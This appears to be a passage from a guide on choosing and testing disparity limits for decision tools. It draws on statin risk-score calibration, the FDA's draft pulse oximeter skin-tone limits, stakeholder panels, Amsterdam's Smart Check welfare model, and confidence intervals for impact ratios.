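A single cut-off can treat groups differently if the scores are miscalibrated. Suppose a hospital prescribes statins to everyone whose predicted risk of a heart attack or stroke is at least 7.5%. The predictions are accurate in group A, but people in group B with a predicted risk of 7.5% have an actual risk of only 5%, so the effective cut-off for group B is 5%. Someone with an actual risk of 6% would get a statin in group B but not in group A. At the cut-off, doctors treat 73 people in group B to prevent one heart attack or stroke, compared with 48 in group A.

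If the model instead underestimated group B's risk, so that a predicted 7.5% meant an actual 10%, some people with a risk of 9% would go untreated. Average calibration across all scores can hide either problem, because a model may be accurate for most patients but wrong at the treatment threshold.

Foryciarz's team measured this directly with threshold calibration error, which is the cut-off minus the actual event rate among people who score exactly at the cut-off. In the example, group B's error is 7.5 − 5 = +2.5 points. A positive error means the model overestimates risk and doctors treat too early, and a negative one means they treat too late.

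The team combined six long-running US heart studies, which gave them 25,619 people aged 40 to 79 with no earlier heart disease and no statin prescription. They divided these people into Black women, Black men, and women and men of all other races. They trained a model on 80% of the data, kept 10% for recalibration and tested on the remaining 10%. They then tried two fairness corrections, group recalibration and equalised odds. Group recalibration adjusts the scores separately in each group until they match that group's observed event rates. Equalised odds penalises the model during training if its false positive and false negative rates differ between groups. *Creating Fair Models of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease* (2018) had already examined the performance that heart-risk models lose when developers build fairness into them.

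| Result, in percentage points | Uncorrected model | Group recalibration | Equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error at 7.5%, all patients | +1.2 | −0.1 | +3.3 |
| Calibration error at 20%, all patients | +0.6 | 0.0 | −23.6 |
| Spread of that error between groups at 7.5% | 0.4 | Below 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Spread of that error between groups at 20% | 1.6 | 3.8 | 3.9 |

(The spread is the standard deviation across the four groups.)

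Imposing equalised odds reduced the spread of false positive rates at the 7.5% cut-off from 9.4 percentage points to 5.4, and the model ranked patients almost as well as before. But the predicted risks no longer matched actual risks, as the guideline assumes they do. A predicted risk of 7.5% corresponded to an actual risk of about 4.2%, and a predicted 20% to about 44%. A doctor following the guideline would have started statins too early and held back high doses until patients were in serious danger.

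Group recalibration fixed the problem at 7.5% but widened the spread of false negative rates there from 2.0 points to 3.8. An auditor who looked only at error rates would have concluded that it made the model less fair. Recalibration was less successful at 20%, where the calibration error for Black men went from +3.3 points to −7.1, perhaps because few people in the recalibration data had such a high risk. The test set had only 2,562 people, so the estimates at 20% are rough, but the equalised-odds error there is too large to be due to chance.

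Pfohl and colleagues asked whether fairness corrections leave any group of patients better off. Using insurance records of US patients aged 40 to 75, they compared ordinary training with several alternatives, including separate models for each group, penalties for unequal performance, and training that concentrates on whichever group the model performs worst on. None of the alternatives consistently gave more net benefit than a single ordinary model trained on all patients. Some helped particular groups a little, but only by improving calibration. After the researchers adjusted the cut-offs to allow for miscalibration, no alternative beat the ordinary model for any group.

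They also tested equalised-odds penalties of different strengths. A light penalty did little or no harm and slightly improved calibration, but a heavy one pulled the scores towards the average risk and sharply reduced net benefit in every group. Most of the loss came from miscalibration, so adjusting the cut-offs recovered much of it.

These results depend on two assumptions that a hospital should check. Pfohl and colleagues assumed that the records capture heart attacks and strokes equally well in every group. If one group sees doctors less often and its strokes go unrecorded, a model can look well calibrated while underestimating that group's risk. They also assumed that everyone above the cut-off can have treatment, which is reasonable for statins because they are cheap, but not for more expensive care such as a place in a specialist clinic.

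If a guideline sets the cut-off, calibration at that cut-off is the natural measure for a disparity limit. The guideline doesn't set the limit itself, but it helps narrow the range. Under the 2026 guideline, a risk of 3% calls for a discussion and a risk of 5% for treatment. If a model overestimated risk by two points in one group, members of that group with a 3% risk would get the advice meant for people at 5%. A hospital could therefore decide that two points is too much and set its limit at, say, half a point, but it would still have to explain why it chose half a point rather than one.

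### Limits on a gap: the pulse oximeter draft

Regulators rarely write a disparity limit into a technical standard, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed one for pulse oximeters. These devices usually clip to a finger and use light to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries. Melanin in the skin absorbs some of the light, and the devices tend to read too high on dark skin. This error has the same effect as a miscalibrated risk score. If doctors give oxygen when the reading falls below 90%, and the device reads 1.5 points too high for one group, patients in that group don't get oxygen until their true level falls below 88.5%.

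A 2024 analysis that pooled 15 studies and more than 200,000 patients found that Black patients were 67% more likely than white patients to have low blood oxygen that the device missed. Abrams (2025) summarises the analysis in *Bias in measuring blood oxygen in patients with dark skin*, a comment for the advocacy group Public Citizen.

The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) appeared as a draft on 7 January 2025. It asks manufacturers to test each new device on at least 150 healthy adults, whose oxygen a laboratory lowers in steps while staff compare the device's readings with blood samples. The manufacturer sorts participants into three groups by their place on the ten-level Monk Skin Tone scale (1–4, 5–7 and 8–10), with at least a quarter of participants in each. The study should produce 3,000 or more pairs of readings. To succeed, a device has to meet three criteria:

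- **Overall accuracy.** The root mean square error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large mistakes, is below 3 points across all participants.
- **Gap between skin-tone groups.** The largest difference in average error between any two groups is below 3.5 points when true saturation is 70% to 85%, and below 1.5 points when it is above 85%.
- **Gap by measured skin colour.** The same two limits apply to a 100-point difference on a scale that an instrument calculates from the colour of the skin at the sensor.

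The manufacturer has to show each result with 95% confidence. If the observed gap above 85% saturation is 1.2 points but the confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 1.7, the device fails. A manufacturer that tests too few people therefore can't show that its gap is small enough. Small samples usually have the opposite effect. In a hiring audit, for example, having few applicants tends to protect the employer because it makes a gap hard to prove.

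The accuracy criterion pools all participants, so it does not set a performance floor for each group. Suppose the typical error is 2 points for three quarters of the participants and 3.6 points for the quarter with the darkest skin. The overall error is then 2.5 points, which is below the limit of 3. The two gap criteria might miss this, because they compare average errors, in which readings that are too high cancel out readings that are too low. A performance floor would catch it by limiting the typical error to 3 points in every group.

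### Where 3.5 and 1.5 came from

An FDA advisory panel concluded in November 2022 that oximeters performed differently on dark skin and that this put patients at risk. The panel met again in February 2024 to discuss a proposal that already contained the limits of 3.5 and 1.5 points. The minutes of that meeting, *Anesthesiology and Respiratory Therapy Devices Panel Meeting* (2024), record how FDA staff explained these limits.

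One FDA doctor told the panel that the limits reflected current technology and clinical relevance. Staff had modelled them on laboratory data from oximeters that already performed well. An FDA statistician added that the limits also depended on what a study of 24 people, the size then proposed, could reliably detect.

Sample size no longer explains why the limits are not tighter. Panel members objected that 24 people were too few, and the 2025 draft raised the number to 150. A larger study can detect smaller gaps, but the limits stayed at 3.5 and 1.5. The FDA can still point to what good devices achieve, but this shows that the limits are feasible, not that a gap of 1.4 points is harmless.

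Several panel members questioned the limits on medical grounds. Naresh Punjabi, a lung specialist, noted that doctors diagnose sleep-related breathing disorders partly from drops of 3 points in oxygen saturation, so a permitted gap of 3.5 points is larger than the drop they look for. Thomas Wiswell, who treats newborns, worried about patients with critical heart conditions. Karla Ballman, a biostatistician, said the acceptable difference was more a clinical question than a statistical one. She supported a pass-or-fail rule because it would push manufacturers to build devices that work for everyone.

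Jeffrey Feldman, an anaesthesiologist, would have asked whether the device is accurate enough for every patient, whatever their skin tone, rather than how much its accuracy differs between groups. In effect, he was arguing for a minimum level of performance rather than a limit on disparity. The argument is good for a measuring device, where better accuracy for one group does not disadvantage another, but weaker for hiring, where applicants compete for the same places.

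Manufacturers disagreed. A Medtronic representative wanted more research before the FDA set any limit on the gap, while Masimo's chief science officer recommended tightening the overall accuracy requirement from 3 points to 2.

Later critics focused on what would happen after the test. Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* reports that specialists writing in the medical journal *JAMA* called the draft a great step forward but warned of unintended consequences. According to Abrams, they worried in part that stricter testing could make oximeters more expensive and harder to get. Abrams responds with test results for 33 devices, priced from $10 to $5,999, that showed little relationship between price and accuracy. Thirteen failed even the FDA's 2013 accuracy standard. Abrams complains that the FDA has never recalled an oximeter for poor performance, and wants each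 label to state the measured performance gap between the lightest and darkest skin instead of a general assurance that the device performs comparably.

Abrams reports that the average error in the 2024 analysis was only about 1.16 points in Black patients. A gap of that size between groups could fall within the 1.5-point limit, yet the same analysis found a large difference in missed cases. A modest average can include some very large individual errors, which are the ones that delay treatment. An organisation that limits an average gap should therefore also count the serious failures in each group.

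The draft has no legal force, and even a final version would only make recommendations. The FDA's web page still marked it as a draft in April 2026. The 2013 version advised manufacturers to include people with dark skin in their tests, but Sleep Review reports that only 25% of the summaries manufacturers have filed since 2016 mention race, ethnicity or skin colour. Undark (2025) reports that manufacturers of devices already on sale could submit performance data for a 30-day review and add a statement about skin tones to the label.

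An accurate citation would therefore be "the limit the FDA proposed in its January 2025 draft", and not "the FDA standard".

### Whom the numbers were made for

A medical source is credible because it rests on tests with real patients, so it matters who those patients were. The 2013 oximeter guidance recommended ten participants, 15% of them (one or two people) with dark skin. The 2025 draft is far better on this point, but it still recommends testing on healthy adults with even skin tone. Panel members pointed out that poor circulation also distorts readings and may interact with skin pigment. Poor circulation is common among the very ill patients for whom the readings matter most.

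Statin guidelines have a similar weakness. The 2013 committee assumed that statins cut risk by the same proportion in every group. Diao and colleagues note that trials historically included too few women, although later evidence suggests that women and men benefit about equally. The harms could also differ. If side effects made the drug twice as burdensome for one group, the second version of net benefit would raise that group's cut-off from 7.5% to 15%. A hospital that applies one cut-off to everybody assumes that no such difference exists, and it should look for evidence before relying on that assumption.

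Some medical sources have included race in their calculations. Doctors use a formula to estimate kidney function from a blood test, and the 2009 version of a widely used US formula multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients. A white patient and a Black patient of the same age and sex, with identical blood tests, could therefore get estimates of 18 and 21. US patients start to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant at 20 or below, so the Black patient would have to get sicker to qualify. Until a 2021 revision removed race, a hospital could have cited this respected formula to support a practice that delayed transplants for Black patients.

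The older heart-risk equations also used race. They had separate versions for Black and white patients and tended to give Black adults higher risk estimates. PREVENT leaves race out, which changes who gets treatment. At the 5% cut-off, the share of Black adults who take statins or should be offered them fell by 4.3 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for white adults. Under the weaker recommendations, that share rose by 6.2 points for Black adults and 12.5 points for white adults. Black Americans die of heart disease and stroke at higher rates than white Americans, and Diao and colleagues warn that existing gaps in treatment may widen.

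Whether the change is unfair depends on calibration. If the older equations overestimated Black patients' risk, PREVENT has corrected some overtreatment, but if PREVENT underestimates that risk, the new guideline withholds a useful drug. Diao and colleagues counted recommendations and did not check which patients later had heart attacks, so their figures don't measure calibration. A hospital can test it with its own records by comparing actual event rates among Black and white patients who score about 5%. PREVENT also takes kidney function as an input, so the hospital should confirm that its laboratory no longer uses the 2009 formula, which would bring race back into the heart-risk score through the kidney estimate.

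Automation can also change what a cut-off means. Khan and Eaton describe the PREVENT score as the start of a process in which the doctor considers family history and other factors that the equations omit, orders a scan if the decision is still uncertain, and discusses the decision with the patient. The 3% cut-off especially depends on that discussion. Software that prescribes or refuses treatment on the score alone applies the same number without the safeguards that made it acceptable.

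The evidence behind a cut-off, such as a drug trial, concerns whether treatment does more good than harm at a given risk. It supports treating two people with the same risk alike. It cannot establish whether a health system should do more for a group whose risk is higher because of poverty or past discrimination, because that depends on what people owe each other.

The hypothetical employer can't take a number from either source, because heart risk and blood oxygen have no bearing on the harm of losing an interview, but it can borrow the methods. Suppose its tool predicts each applicant's chance of doing the job well and invites everyone at 50% or above. Among the people it later hires from just above that cut-off, 50% of the men and 65% of the women do well. If the interviews filtered both sexes in the same way, the tool is underestimating women and holding them to a higher standard. The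 cut-off also gives a weight of 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 in the net benefit formula, so the employer is treating a wasted interview as being as bad as a missed good candidate, which would be hard to defend for most jobs.

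## Choosing the number with stakeholders

An organisation usually still has to make a value judgement after searching the law and health guidelines for a number. The hypothetical employer can count the women its tool turned away, but neither Title VII nor a statin guideline settles how many lost interviews are too many. An organisation can decide this through stakeholder deliberation, a structured discussion in which affected people, experts and decision-makers give reasons for and against a proposed number.

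Deliberation can add knowledge that analysts lack. A rejected applicant knows how losing an interview harms someone, and a nurse may know which patients a hospital tool is likely to fail. Deliberation also gives the people the limit will affect a say in it, and they may accept a number they dislike if they had a fair chance to argue against it.

Consulting stakeholders cannot make an unlawful practice lawful. If a panel recommended a lower cut-off for women, a US employer that followed the advice could break the ban on separate cut-offs for employment tests. Consultation also cannot make up for weak data. The FDA's advisers on oximeters could question the proposed limits, but they could not make a study of 24 people more informative. A panel might agree on a five-point limit for an employer with 40 applicants, but that is too few people to show whether the tool meets it.

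### Who takes part

The first step is to choose the participants and write down who is missing. The hypothetical employer would want recent applicants of both sexes (including some it rejected), recruiters, managers who work with the people it hires, a statistician, and someone with the authority to adopt the result.

An organisation choosing a threshold could consult members of the public drawn at random, as citizen panels and juries often do. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026) describes a jury of Brussels residents that discussed an AI system for distributing electricity during brownouts. A jury suits that subject because a power cut can affect anyone, but most members of a random panel on hiring would never have applied to the employer. A standing council of representatives would bring experience, but its members may differ from the people they speak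 for.

A common mistake is letting unaffected people speak for affected ones. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that people who do not receive welfare overestimate how much recipients trust AI in welfare decisions, even when researchers reward them for a realistic guess.

Participants can also help decide which groups to compare. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed 73 studies of fairness in medical AI. Of these, 90% defined groups by demographic characteristics, mostly sex, race or ethnicity, and age. Only 19% used socioeconomic characteristics such as income or insurance, 14% used clinical ones, and none looked at disability.

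They then interviewed 28 patients, clinicians and developers about three AI tools under consideration at Stanford Health Care, a hospital system in California. One question was whether some patients or clinicians were more likely than others to come to harm. The answers pointed to 11 groups, most of which an audit by race and sex would miss:

- LabAlert tells doctors when a blood test is probably unnecessary because the result will be stable. A clinician worried about patients who restart blood thinners after a bleed. Their results can look stable, but they still need several more days of monitoring.
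- HeartRead searches heart tracings for signs of a rare thickening of the heart muscle. A developer pointed out that a pattern that suggests disease in someone of northern European ancestry can be normal in a young Black athlete.
- SendOff predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. A clinician and a group of patients named people with limited English, who may misunderstand their medication instructions and come back for that reason.

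None of the 73 studies had compared patients by English proficiency. But the interviews, all from one health system, produced concerns rather than measurements. Stanford would have to record each patient's preferred language reliably before it could calculate a gap for people with limited English.

### From private answers to a shared limit

The organisation has to explain the measure to participants. Few people intuitively understand "a selection-rate difference of five points". They can more easily judge a statement such as "Of every 100 men who apply, 30 get an interview, and of every 100 women, 25 do", shown with a few anonymous applications from either side of the cut-off. Researchers have also shown people two models, asked which is fairer and inferred their preferred measure from the answers. This is less work for participants, but they can't object to a measure they haven't seen.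 When this step fails, it is usually because people have misunderstood the measure but politely agree, so the facilitator should ask everyone to interpret an example before moving on.

Participants should then write down a first answer privately, before they see any reference number. In a 1974 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25% among people who had seen 10 and 45% among those who had seen 65. Opening a meeting with the four-fifths rule could have the same effect, and a panel that then settled near 0.8 would seem to confirm the rule independently. The tool's 7-point gap can also act as an anchor, so the employer should not reveal it until the panel has chosen a limit.

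The next step is to show what several limits would mean. If the tool selects 300 of the 1,000 men, the figures for the 600 women are:

| Largest gap allowed | Impact ratio at that gap | Fewest women selected | Shortfall compared with the men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 1.00 | 180 | 0 |
| 2 points | 0.93 | 168 | 12 |
| 5 points | 0.83 | 150 | 30 |
| 6 points | 0.80 | 144 | 36 |
| 10 points | 0.67 | 120 | 60 |

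Panel members who thought ten points sounded small may change their minds when they see that it means 60 missing interviews. The panel also needs to know who would lose out under a stricter limit. With only 438 places, equal rates would mean about 274 men and 164 women, so 26 of the 300 men would lose an interview. Showing only one of these effects in a table steers the panel towards an answer.

Discussion comes next, and the main danger is that experts or confident speakers will dominate it. The facilitator can ask the affected people to speak first and limit the statistician to answering questions. Applicants and managers could also meet separately before they meet together. In the Delphi method, participants answer anonymously without meeting, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again.

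To reach a decision, the panel can repeat the private question and take the median answer. Unlike an average, the median barely moves if one person demands a limit of zero or 50 points. The panel could also vote between fixed options, but a majority can override the people whom the gap harms. Another option is to negotiate until everybody agrees, which lets any one member block a result.

Whatever method it uses, the organisation should record participants' first and final answers, their reasons, and any objections. If it records only that "the panel agreed on five points", readers cannot tell whether the members all wanted about five or were split between zero and ten.

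### The limits that 18 people set

In *EARN Fairness* (short for explain, ask, review and negotiate), Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) tried out much of this procedure with a model that rates people's credit as good or bad. Their 18 participants were 18 to 47 years old and had no background in AI. Fourteen were Asian, and none took part as a lender or regulator. The researchers recruited them through public and university social media and gave each a £20 voucher.

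Each participant first spent an hour alone with a researcher and an interactive display. The display showed a model built from a standard dataset of 1,000 German credit records, and participants could compare its results by age, gender and foreign-worker status. They could also click on individual applicants and change a rating to see how the fairness measures moved. They then ranked their three favourite measures and set three limits: the largest acceptable gap between groups such as men and women, the largest acceptable gap between combined groups such as young women and older men, and a minimum score for fairness to individuals, where 100% means that the model treats everyone consistently.

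| Limit | Lowest answer | Median | Mean | Highest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between groups | 0% | 9% | 9.3% | 30% |
| Gap between combined groups | 0% | 10% | 13.0% | 32% |
| Fairness to individuals (minimum) | 70% | 95% | 92.4% | 100% |

The participants disagreed more than the averages show. Ten of the 18 would have accepted a gap of 7 points, like the hypothetical employer's, and the other eight would have found it too large. Only two people gave the same three answers.

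Luo and colleagues sorted the reasons into six kinds, and some people gave more than one:

| Reason | People |
|---|---|
| Some unfairness is unavoidable in practice | 10 |
| Groups or individuals should have perfect equality | 5 |
| A limit can be looser when it takes more characteristics into account | 4 |
| The limit should depend on the characteristic, such as age or gender | 1 |
| More fairness may mean less accuracy | 1 |
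| The law should supply the starting point | 1 |

The most common reason supports a limit above zero but not any particular number. One participant thought that "absolute perfection in fairness and accuracy is unattainable" and chose 10 points, but the same reasoning would support 2 points or 20. The participant who wanted to start from the law and adjust from there ended up with a limit of zero. The third reason deserves a challenge in discussion, because seven participants allowed a wider gap between combined groups than between single ones, although someone in a badly treated combined group loses just as much as someone in a badly treated single group.

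According to Luo and colleagues, the participants were stricter on average than the law expects. This isn't always true, because the researchers took the legal standard to be a ratio of 0.8, while the participants set limits on differences. If 70% of the best-placed group gets a good credit rating, the ratio permits a gap of 14 points, so the participants' average limit of 9.3 points is stricter. At the hypothetical employer's selection rate of 30%, the ratio permits a gap of only 6 points, so the participants' limit is looser.

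The display may also have influenced the answers. Participants set each limit with a slider, and measures turned green or red depending on whether the model passed, so they could see which limits the model would meet before choosing one.

In the second stage, 17 of the participants met in three teams to agree on measures, but not limits. Equal selection rates, the measure behind the four-fifths rule, had been nobody's first choice. The favourites were conditional statistical parity, which compares groups among people who are alike in a relevant way, such as having the same job, and counterfactual fairness, which requires the decision to stay the same if only a person's age, gender or foreign-worker status changes.

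The first team voted to narrow the options, then split three to three between two measures. The second team had everyone defend their choices in turn, but nobody changed their mind, and a vote failed because the team would accept only a unanimous result. The third team held a debate in which two members did much of the talking. All three teams finally combined the rival measures, using one as the main check and one or two others as backup.

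Combining measures let each side keep the one it cared about, but a team that has to choose a single number can't do this. The study is therefore good evidence that ordinary people can set limits and explain them, but it provides no evidence on whether they can agree on a single limit.

### Panels that set pass marks

For decades, testing organisations have asked panels to turn judgements into numbers. In the most widely used method, which William Angoff described in 1971, experts imagine a candidate who is only just competent and estimate the probability that this person would answer each question correctly. The sum of an expert's estimates is the score that expert expects the candidate to get, and the average of these scores across the panel becomes the pass mark.

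Here is an example with three experts and a test of five questions:

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 3.5 |
| Expert B | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 3.0 |
| Expert C | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 4.0 |

The average is 3.5, so a candidate needs four correct answers to pass. The standard deviation of the three totals is 0.5. Dividing by the square root of 3 gives a standard error of about 0.3 marks, which roughly indicates how much the result depends on who sat on the panel. Many panels now add a second round, in which the experts see how real candidates performed, discuss their differences and estimate again.

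The 2014 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three US professional associations publish jointly, recommends that the documentation for such a panel describe how the organisers chose the members, the members' qualifications and training, what feedback they received about the effects of their first answers, and whether they could confer. It should also report how much their judgements varied and, where feasible, how different another panel's result might have been. An organisation could use almost the same list for a panel on a disparity limit.

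Under US law, the reasons for a cut-off also matter. Section 1607.5(H) of the Uniform Guidelines requires cut-off scores to be reasonable and consistent with normal expectations of competent work. An employer with plenty of qualified applicants may set a higher cut-off but should consider its adverse impact.

In *Guardians Association v. Civil Service Commission* (1980), a federal appeals court rejected New York City's cut-off for a police exam. The city had chosen the score that would fill its vacancies, although the exam was not precise enough to rank candidates. The court suggested that the city could have based the cut-off on a professional estimate of the ability the job required, or at least on a natural break in the scores.

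*Lanning v. SEPTA* (1999) concerned a transit police force in Philadelphia that required applicants to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes. About 60% of men and 12% of women passed, an impact ratio of 0.2. An appeals court held that the cut-off had to reflect the minimum qualifications necessary for the job, and sent the case back. The force won in 2002, partly because a study found that people who passed the run had success rates of 70% to 90% on the job's physical standards, compared with 5% to 20% for those who failed.

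These panels and cases concern decision cut-offs, so they are only a partial guide to setting disparity limits. An Angoff panel estimates how borderline candidates perform, which researchers can check, whereas nobody can observe the correct size of a gap between men and women. A panel setting a disparity limit can use the same procedure and record-keeping, but it can't claim to have measured the correct limit.

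### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam consulted the people its algorithm would affect, but the project still ended in disagreement about what counted as fair. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to identify welfare applications that should be investigated. An investigation can involve bank records and home visits, and in more than half of cases the city found no wrongdoing. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people and find more incorrect applications.

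Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes a model that used 15 facts about each applicant and flagged anyone with a risk score above 0.56. The city chose the false positive share as its fairness measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This share is the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by the group's size.

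The choice mattered a great deal, as the first model's results show:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Who fares worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flags | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive share (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate, among people with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
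| Share of flagged people whom the model flags wrongly | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

The gap was 4 points on the city's measure but 18 among applicants who had done nothing wrong. An honest applicant would probably care more about the second figure.

In late 2021 the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 residents and representatives of interest groups. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) quotes a longtime member, Anke van der Vliet: "We distrusted it from the start." After two more meetings, the council advised the city in March 2022 to stop. It considered it disproportionate to process everyone's personal data when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the council also called the use of age discriminatory and objected to the lack of democratic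 control.

The developers removed age and some other variables but continued with the project. When they tested the first model in 2022, it was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. They adjusted the weights in the training data until most of that gap disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. They also checked the caseworkers' own decisions, which few organisations do, and found the opposite pattern, with caseworkers more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

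Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected that correcting for one characteristic does not correct for combinations of characteristics. The adjusted model might still treat women with a migration background unfairly, for example.

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the adjusted model. The bias had reversed: the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. It also led to more investigations. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the cut-off was too low, because over half of the cases in the training data had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. A higher cut-off could have reduced the number of investigations, but a low cut-off would not explain why the bias changed direction.

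Accounts of the pilot conflict. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's final evaluation found that the model seemed to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the bias analysis was inconclusive. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the tool, also lists better detection and more equal treatment as advantages, but as reasons for holding the pilot. Lighthouse Reports obtained the pilot's counts for each group, so its less favourable account is more convincing.

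Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023, and the city council agreed the following April. He had required that the city be able to rule out unintended discrimination with certainty, which no pilot could have established. The city had chosen a fairness measure, but neither its register entry nor Lighthouse Reports' reconstruction mentions a limit on it. Without a limit, the officials who wanted another year of testing and the critics who wanted to stop had no agreed way to judge the gaps found in the pilot.

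A limit would also have let the city judge its caseworkers by the same standard. After abandoning Smart Check, Amsterdam went back to a process that its own analysis had found biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, told the Pulitzer Center reporters that returning to it was also a decision.

### A committee that publishes its reasons

The Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit brings together a committee to consider one disputed algorithm and publishes the committee's reasoning, so that other organisations can draw on it much as lawyers draw on past cases. It calls the result "algoprudence".

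In 2023 Algorithm Audit examined a model that Rotterdam had used from 2017 to 2021 to choose which welfare recipients to re-examine. The advice appears in El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023), *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*. It came from a committee of two people from ombudsman's offices, two academics and an alderman from another city. Algorithm Audit's researchers had also consulted people who had been re-examined. According to Leiden University's *Algoprudence* (2023), Algorithm Audit presented the advice to the Dutch minister for digitalisation on 29 November, within days of Amsterdam's decision to stop Smart Check.

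The committee would allow such profiling under strict conditions. It accepted six of the 17 variables it considered and rejected the rest, giving reasons for each. It accepted missed appointments because they have some connection with whether a person is cooperating. It rejected postcodes because they can stand in for ethnic origin, and caseworkers' ratings of assertiveness because they are subjective. The committee also wanted cities to keep selecting some people at random, so that they would have an unbiased sample for checking the model.

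The committee's view of a variable depended on how the city would use the results. People who struggle to read make more mistakes on forms, so including low literacy as a variable can help a model find those mistakes. The committee rejected this variable because it assumed that a re-examination would be stressful. It would allow more such variables if the city used the results to help people correct their mistakes. The same reasoning applies to a disparity limit, since a gap in who is offered help does a different kind of harm from a gap in who is investigated.

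The committee accepted the use of age, which Amsterdam's Participation Council had called discriminatory. It noted that cities already treat age as relevant when they exempt people above pension age from re-examination. Because both bodies gave reasons, another city can compare their arguments and decide which fits its own case.

The advice is not binding and sets no numeric limit. It includes a caveat that some statements may not match every member's view, but doesn't identify the points on which members differed. Dutch public bodies have since gained a more general source. TNO's *Fair profiling with algorithms?* (2026) describes a practical guideline on profiling algorithms that the national standards body NEN published in June 2026.

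### Influence or cover

Critics suspect that organisations invite people to take part to make a finished decision look democratic. *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (2025) calls this "citizenwashing" and contrasts the promise of EU citizen panels on virtual worlds and AI with how they worked in practice. OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* likewise observes that participation often has little impact because it is disconnected from where officials make decisions.

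Smart Check partly supports the critics. The Participation Council first heard about the project about two years after design work began, and elected city councillors heard about the pilot only in the month of its planned launch. The openresearch.amsterdam account credits residents with a crucial role in the development phase, and they did get age removed from the model, a change the developers could make without giving up the project. But when the residents' council advised the city to stop, the city carried on for another 20 months, until the pilot's results made the project hard to defend.

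The Stanford interviews came at a better time, while the hospital system was still considering the tools, and they included an open question whose answers could add groups to an audit. Mahamadou and colleagues don't report whether Stanford changed any of the tools as a result, so even these interviews are evidence that participation produces useful information, but not that it changes decisions.

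These two cases suggest what the hypothetical employer should do, though they can't establish a rule. Before the first meeting, it can state in writing what the panel is free to decide, such as any limit from 0 to 10 points or a recommendation not to use the tool at all. Afterwards, it can respond to each recommendation and explain why it rejected any. If it has already bought the tool and will not change it, it should call the meeting a briefing and not cite attendees as support for its limit.

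## Testing whether the system meets the threshold

The impact ratio of 0.767 is exact for the hypothetical employer's 1,600 applicants, but it is only an estimate of how the tool treats men and women in general. Another 1,600 applicants of the same kind would produce a somewhat different ratio, even with the same tool. Housing lawyers face the same difficulty when their data come from samples, and *Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* (2023) reviews the methods for dealing with it.

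A two-proportion test checks whether chance alone could plausibly explain the gap. It starts from the assumption that men and women are equally likely to be selected. The best estimate of that shared chance is the overall selection rate, 438 / 1,600 = 27.4%. The calculation then compares the observed gap with the gap that luck would typically produce:

Standard error = √[0.274 × 0.726 × (1/1,000 + 1/600)] = 0.023

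z = (0.30 − 0.23) / 0.023 = 3.04

If the tool treated the sexes alike, a gap this large in either direction would turn up in about 0.25% of rounds (one in 400). That is well under the usual 5% cut-off, so the gap is statistically significant.

The employer's limit is a ratio of 0.8, though, not perfect equality. To see what the data say about 0.8, it needs a confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. For a ratio, statisticians usually work with the natural logarithm:

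Standard error of ln(ratio) = √[(1 − 0.30)/300 + (1 − 0.23)/138] = 0.089

95% interval = 0.767 × e^(±1.96 × 0.089) = 0.64 to 0.91

The interval excludes 1, which agrees with the significance test, but it includes 0.8. If the true ratio were exactly 0.8, the employer would see a ratio of 0.767 or less about a third of the time. The employer therefore has good evidence that its tool selects women at a lower rate than men, but weak evidence that the true ratio is below 0.8.

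### Very small and very large samples

With few applicants, the ratio can be almost meaningless. Suppose an employer selects 6 of 20 men and 2 of 10 women. The ratio is 0.67, and selecting one more woman would make it 1.0. If the employer had chosen the eight people at random, two or fewer would have been women 45% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from roughly 0.16 to 2.7, a range that includes severe discrimination against either group.

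At the other extreme, a tool might select 50% of 100,000 men and 49% of 100,000 women. The ratio is 0.98 and the interval is 0.97 to 0.99, so the tool clearly meets a limit of 0.8. Yet z is about 4.5, so this one-point gap is statistically more significant than the hypothetical employer's seven-point gap.

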